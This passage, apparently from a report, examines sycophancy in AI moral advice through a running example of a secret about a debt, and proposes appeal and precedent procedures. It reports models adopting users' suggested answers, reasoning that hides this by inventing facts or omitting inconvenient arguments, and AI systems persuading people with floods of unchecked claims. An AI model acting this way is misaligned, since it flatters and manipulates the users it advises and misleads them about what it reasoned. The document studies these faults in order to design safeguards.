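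Adding worked examples to the prompt takes less effort than training, but it reduces some faults and worsens others. Four carefully chosen examples cut the rate of siding with the narrator to 26.8% and the rate of order flips to 2.1%. They also raised the rate of accepting the user's framing to 29.0%, and the model called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5.

A better safeguard is for the system to request a verdict twice on the same facts, once as if the brother were asking and once as if his wife were. If each verdict favors the person asking, neither should be trusted. The researchers used essentially this method to measure siding with the narrator, and it exposed a fault that swapping the options had missed. For the argument graph, the system could also rewrite every argument in the same plain form before scoring it, so that "Maya must, as a matter of basic dignity, tell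 her" is scored only on the reason it contains.

### Reasoning towards the user's answer

Asking a model to reason step by step before answering might stop it from agreeing too quickly. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, tested this on six models with about 3,100 factual questions and a similar number without a right answer, including 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas. Each model first answered a neutral version of each question. The researchers then suggested a different answer, attributing it to the user or to a Stanford professor, and counted how often the model adopted it.

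Reasoning usually made the models harder to sway. When Qwen-2.5-7B had answered a factual question correctly, the professor's suggestion changed its answer 83.9% of the time without reasoning and 20.7% with it. For o3-mini, the rates were 21.8% and 11.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose with reasoning, from 16.0% to 25.1%. All six models are old by current standards.

The models followed suggestions more often on questions without a right answer, whether or not they reasoned first. Kim and Flanigan found that brief reasoning made models more likely to follow a note about a moral question, so Maya's user can't count on reasoning to prevent this.

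When reasoning doesn't prevent sycophancy, it can disguise it. Feng and colleagues examined how three open-weight models reasoned when they adopted a suggested answer. On factual questions, the reasoning often supported a different answer, or none, before jumping to the suggested one. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact to support the suggestion. On questions without a right answer, the most common fault was listing the suggested option's advantages and ignoring its drawbacks. The length, vocabulary and sentence structure of the reasoning hardly changed, so these features didn't reveal the sycophancy.

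People also write one-sided arguments for views they sincerely hold, so a one-sided argument alone doesn't prove sycophancy. The evidence of sycophancy here is that the same model had chosen a different answer when nobody suggested one.

When an argument graph is one-sided, an argument is missing from it. Suppose the user has sent d and clearly wants Maya to tell, and the model records b, c and d but leaves out a, the promise. Every attack in the graph is correct, and the system correctly calculates the grounded extension as {b, d}. It then firmly advises Maya to tell, although the full graph supports neither verdict.

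The best check copies the experiment by giving a separate run of the model all the facts, including d, but not the user's opinion. The system then compares the two sets of arguments. A difference suggests that something other than the facts influenced the model, though it doesn't show which verdict is better.

The separate run could also list everything that matters in the case, which models seem to do well. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, by the philosophers Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar, re-examines MoReBench, a benchmark that scores models' answers to moral dilemmas against criteria written by experts. Strong models had scored only about 60 to 75%. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the criteria themselves. On 100 dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84 to 89% of what the experts had listed. Lists from four small models covered 81 to 86%, even though those models'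 ordinary answers scored below 59%.

Many of the experts' criteria also broke the benchmark's rule against favouring one line of argument. After Zhu and Lazar had models rewrite 44% of the criteria in more general terms, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Looser criteria are easier to meet, and GPT-5.4, which proposed the rewrites, was also one of the models scored. Even so, the low scores seem to reflect the test more than the models' ignorance of the moral considerations.

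Zhu and Lazar limit this conclusion to structured dilemmas, and accept that a model could do well on them and still be swayed by irrelevant framing. So a model that can identify every consideration in Maya's case may still omit the inconvenient one to suit the user. If the list from the separate run includes the promise but the graph doesn't, the system should add it to the graph.

### Talking the user out of a good objection

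Sometimes the user concedes when the model should have. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, either an AI or a human tried to persuade participants about a UK policy by text chat. On a 100-point scale of agreement, the AI systems beat ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters included four world champions, had researched the topics, and were competing for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of human persuader.

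Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of checkable claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the other party had lied. So people, like DF-QuAD, may be swayed by many individually weak claims.

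Suppose Maya's user reports d, and the model instantly replies with 300 words about how often frightened people say things they don't mean, how couples usually talk before a big purchase, and what lenders ask about employment. The user can't check any of this and withdraws d. With d gone, the program returns "keep the secret", although the brother has still refused.

The experiments may exaggerate this risk, because the AI systems had instructions to persuade and the topics were public policies. Someone who has just spoken to Maya's brother should be harder to sway about what he said. The AI systems' lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey, typically ten months later. That would be too late to help the wife, who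 would have signed long before.

Limiting AI systems to shorter, slower replies is the safeguard with the best experimental support. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the systems to roughly the debaters' message length and pace, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the systems lost their lead over debaters who had received extra coaching. The restricted systems were still as persuasive as those debaters, who moved opinion by 9.7 points. The researchers changed length and speed together, so it is unclear whether short messages would be enough without the delay.

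A system for disputes should therefore limit the model to one or two claims per reply unless the user asks for more, and check those claims for accuracy, since users often can't. It should also protect users from conceding points without good reason, just as it prevents the model from doing so. If a user withdraws d, the system should ask whether the brother has changed his mind or the user has run out of answers. It should keep d in the graph unless the user has learned something that counts against it.

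## Appeals, human review and precedent

A user can give a good reason, d, and still lose, for instance because the system recorded d without linking it to c. Repeating d to the same model may not help. An appeal sends the dispute to a reviewer who did not give the verdict, and the reviewer's decision can bind the system in later cases.

### The parts of an appeal

Rules on standing determine who may appeal. Leofante and colleagues describe proposals for people to appeal in person, through a representative, or as a group, as in a class action. Maya's user has an obvious claim to standing. Inviting the wife to appeal would give the secret away, but a representative could argue her side without contacting her.

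The person appealing must also state a ground, which identifies the part of the reasoning that went wrong. Four grounds cover most of what can go wrong in an argument graph:

| Ground | Example from Maya's case | What the reviewer checks | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed fact | "He has now said he will not tell her." | Whether the claim is credible and contradicts something on record | Correct the fact and recalculate |
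| Disputed inference | "He promised to tell her, but he has broken promises like that before." | Whether the premise still supports the conclusion | Add the missing attack |
| Disputed value ranking | "Protecting her matters more, because she never agreed to the secrecy." | Whether the user would accept the same reason in other cases | Change the ranking, or give a conditional verdict |
| Disputed rule | "A promise of secrecy should not bind when someone is about to sign a contract without knowing what it hides." | Which other verdicts would change | Rewrite the rule |

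Reply e fits none of these. The system should ask for a ground before rejecting the appeal, because people often complain before they explain why.

Local and global corrections need different levels of review, since no developer could pay a person to examine every disagreement with a chatbot. A separate run of the model could decide appeals about facts and inferences. It would receive the graph and the new claim but not the conversation, which might bias it. People would decide whether to change a ranking or a rule, and would check a random sample of the other appeals.

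The reviewer should then give reasons, saying which ground succeeded or failed and which argument decided it. The system should store those reasons with the facts as they stood at the time. Leofante and colleagues warn that an unstable explanation method can give two users with similar cases drastically different explanations. A reviewer can use the stored records to check whether the cases themselves differed.

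### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic loan refusal. An organisation may make such decisions only if a contract requires them, the law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

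Article 22 of the GDPR still applies in its original form, but the EU may amend the regulation. The European Commission proposed restructuring the article. An early Council draft appeared to drop that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU announced the member states' position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations come next, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

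Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for hiring and credit scoring. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

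Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also applies when a person makes the final decision, but it doesn't give anyone a right to contest that decision. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, asks the EU in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) for guidelines that would link explanations to redress. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published an opinion piece arguing that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides an equivalent right.

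Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, but the amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, delays only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general application date did not change.

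Its practical reach is less clear. The rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk have been postponed to 2 December 2027, so a company could argue that Article 86 does not apply to any system until then. The Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market by that date unless the design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. In *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026), Laura Caroli, a former negotiator of the Act, warned that a hiring system launched before the deadline might stay outside the Act indefinitely.

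The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards. The new articles cover significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

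The UK rules for law enforcement contain an exception that resembles the wife's situation. An authority may withhold these safeguards where necessary, for example to protect other people's rights. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable, with meaningful human involvement, even if the person it affects knows nothing about it.

These laws usually wouldn't apply to Maya's case, because they cover decisions that an organisation makes about a person. Here the chatbot gives advice and Maya decides what to do. The wife could suffer a serious loss, but it would result from her relatives' choices. By contrast, if an employer asks a model whether an employee's lie deserves dismissal and lets the answer take effect automatically, the employee could contest the verdict, even though the model might give the same one in a private conversation.

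Developers can fill this gap voluntarily. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a user could cite such a document when disputing a rule, much as a loan applicant might cite a bank's published criteria. An appeal procedure would also need a reviewer who had to answer users and could order a change.

### Evidence from existing appeals

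Appeals don't automatically make people feel that they have had a fair hearing. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment that compared several designs for appealing social media moderation decisions with having no appeal. None of the designs made people see the system as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel more in control.

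Participants' appeals often went beyond the decision. Some objected to the purpose of moderation, to its automation or to inconsistent treatment. A form that accepted only factual corrections would exclude these objections, so a system for moral disputes should let users contest its rules and cite its verdicts in similar cases.

A 2023 study by Yurrita and colleagues was more encouraging. It asked 267 people about a loan approval scenario. Being able to contest the decision improved their view of the procedure's fairness, and explanations improved their view of the information they received. The study found no evidence that human oversight affected either. Appeals may work better for loan decisions than for moderation, because applicants can point to a wrong income or a missing document. Moral advice probably falls between the two, since d is like a wrong income, while a dispute about promises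 is more like one about what people should be allowed to post.

Both studies measured impressions, so they can't show whether appeals correct mistakes. A sycophantic system that accepted every appeal might get excellent ratings for fairness.

Reversal rates come closer to measuring correction, but they are easy to misread. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram, has overturned the company's original decision in most of the cases it has decided. The Board selects a few difficult or important cases from a very large number of appeals, so its reversal rate is a poor measure of how often Meta gets ordinary decisions wrong. In some of the cases, Meta had already reversed its decision before the Board ruled.

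A developer could learn more by reviewing a random sample of verdicts, including ones that nobody appealed. It could also send reviewers two versions of the same appeal, one that includes the ground for the appeal and one that contains only the complaint. If reviewers reverse the verdict equally often for both versions, they are responding to the complaint, and the appeal procedure has the same fault as the chatbot.

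The Board also shows the difference between local and global contestation. Its decisions on particular posts bind Meta, but Meta only has to respond to its policy recommendations. The Board's charter treats earlier decisions as highly persuasive when the facts and policies are similar. This is weaker than strict precedent, but it requires the Board to explain why it treats similar posts differently.

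### How a decided case constrains the next one

The philosopher John Horty has made the idea of precedent precise. *Modelling and Explaining Legal Case-based Reasoners through Classifiers* (2022) sets out Horty's "reason model", in which each relevant fact, called a factor, favours one side or the other. A precedent has three parts, (*s*, *X*, *x*):

- *s* is the set of factors present in the case
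- *x* is the outcome
- *X* is the reason, meaning the factors favouring *x* that the judge considered enough to outweigh everything on the other side

The decision therefore ranks *X* above all the opposing factors in *s*. It also ranks any set containing *X* above any subset of those opposing factors, because adding support or removing opposition can only strengthen the winning side. A collection of cases is inconsistent if one case ranks a set *V* above a set *W* and another ranks *W* above *V*. A reviewer who starts with a consistent collection may reach any decision that keeps it consistent.

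Suppose reviewers have decided two appeals about Maya. In the first, the brother has assured her that he will tell his wife before the signing. In the second, he has refused.

| | Factors for keeping the secret | Factors for telling | Outcome | Resulting priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | promise, assurance | debt | Keep | {promise, assurance} > {debt} |
| Case 2 | promise | debt, refusal | Tell | {debt, refusal} > {promise} |

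In Case 2, the argument graph allowed either verdict, so the reviewer had to use their own judgment. The reviewer might have chosen "keep", but either way, the decision now limits what the system may say to other people.

Another user then asks about Omar, who promised his sister not to reveal that her shop has failed. Her husband, who doesn't know, is about to guarantee a loan, and she has assured Omar that she will tell him first. The model says "keep the secret", and the user objects. The verdict the system may give depends on what the user adds:

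| What the user adds | Factors for keeping | Factors for telling | Allowed verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I feel you are wrong and my friends agree." | promise, assurance | debt | Keep |
| "She never actually said she would tell him." | promise | debt | Either |
| "She has now refused to tell him." | promise | debt, refusal | Tell |
| "She has refused, and she is afraid he will hurt her." | promise, danger | debt, refusal | Either |

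The first objection adds no factor. The reviewer could switch to "tell" only by giving the debt as the reason, since nothing else favours telling. That would rank {debt} above {promise, assurance}, which reverses the ranking in Case 1. The procedure therefore blocks the switch, however often the user repeats the objection. It would also block a switch to "keep" if a user in the third row pressed for it.

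In the last row, the danger to the sister distinguishes Omar's case from Maya's. The reviewer may now decide "keep", but only by citing the danger. Citing the promise alone would rank {promise} above {debt, refusal} and contradict Case 2. A user who wants an exception therefore has to name a relevant difference, and once the reviewer accepts it, later users can cite it too.

The reason a reviewer gives also determines how far a precedent reaches. If the reviewer in Case 2 had cited only the debt, the priority would be {debt} > {promise}, and "tell" would become compulsory in the second row too, where the sister has neither given an assurance nor refused. Horty's "result model" avoids such broad rulings by treating every factor on the winning side as part of the reason. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) explains that a precedent then binds only *a fortiori*,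 when any differences make the new case at least as strong for the same outcome. This is a good default for moral appeals, because a reviewer who has heard about one family shouldn't unintentionally settle what everyone owes their relatives.

The method depends on an accurate list of factors. If a sycophantic model records "the user is deeply convinced" as a factor for telling, the first objection no longer matches Case 1 and the concession becomes available. Someone has to approve new kinds of factor, and users need a way to propose them, as with ArgEval's list of facts. Like value rankings, factors ignore how much is at stake, so the list needs at least a separate factor for a debt that could ruin someone.

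### Who may make a correction permanent

Precedent makes a system consistent, but the system can then repeat the same mistake in every similar case. Precedent also gives more power to whoever appeals first. When the precedents allow either verdict, as in the second row of Omar's table, the first decision determines the verdict for everyone whose case has the same factors.

The authority to make lasting changes should depend on the ground of appeal. A user should be able to correct the facts of their own case without anyone's permission, if the claim is credible. A reviewer may set a precedent that decides between existing factors. A new factor, ranking or rule affects people who took no part in the appeal, so a panel should decide on it after hearing the best case against the change. The developer shouldn't control the panel's decisions, even if it pays for the panel, because it has an interest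 in pleasing the users who complain.

Users will sometimes still disagree after everyone has given good reasons. One group might hold that a promise to a brother outweighs a stranger's warning about debt, and another that nobody may stay silent while a relative signs away her savings. If the panel can't show that one group has overlooked something, it shouldn't choose between them. It can leave both verdicts open and have the system give a conditional answer. The system can still hold each user to their own earlier choices by keeping precedents that apply only to that user.

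People who file many appeals have an advantage even under careful rules. If reviewers wrongly accept 5% of groundless appeals, and these errors are independent, a campaign group that submits 20 versions of the same groundless appeal has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of winning at least once. If a win creates a binding precedent, the group only needs one.

The group can also choose its cases. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that frequent litigants can settle the cases they expect to lose and fight those likely to produce a favourable rule. A group that wants promises to count for less could submit only stories in which a cruel person demands silence from a kind one, and withdraw any appeal that goes badly.

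The system can reduce both advantages by treating appeals made on the same ground as one appeal, whoever sends them. It should also record withdrawn appeals, so that the group can't hide its failures. Before adopting a rule, the panel should apply it to a random sample of past cases and see which verdicts change. The panel has to judge those changes itself, preferably with help from people who would be worse off under the rule.

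Mistakes will still get through, so the system needs a way to remove a precedent. In law, a higher court can overrule a decision it now considers wrong. A decision can also be *per incuriam*, meaning that the court overlooked a precedent it should have followed. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) models both situations, and lets a court discard a decision that ignored a higher court's precedent. In some earlier models, a single inconsistent decision prevents the whole collection of precedents from forcing an outcome in any new case.

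That difference matters for a chatbot that sometimes gives in to pressure. Suppose it ignores Case 1 and tells an insistent user that Omar should reveal the secret. Under the earlier models, storing that answer as a precedent would allow the chatbot to give the next user the same answer. Under the newer one, the answer can be discarded because the chatbot ignored a reviewer's decision.

A model shouldn't be able to discard a precedent set by a higher body. *When Precedents Clash* holds that a lower court can't ignore a higher court's precedent, even one decided *per incuriam*. Without a similar rule for models, a model under pressure from a user could declare Case 1 a mistake and set it aside. If the model finds a fault in Case 1, it should follow the precedent for now, tell the user about the fault, and refer the question to the panel.
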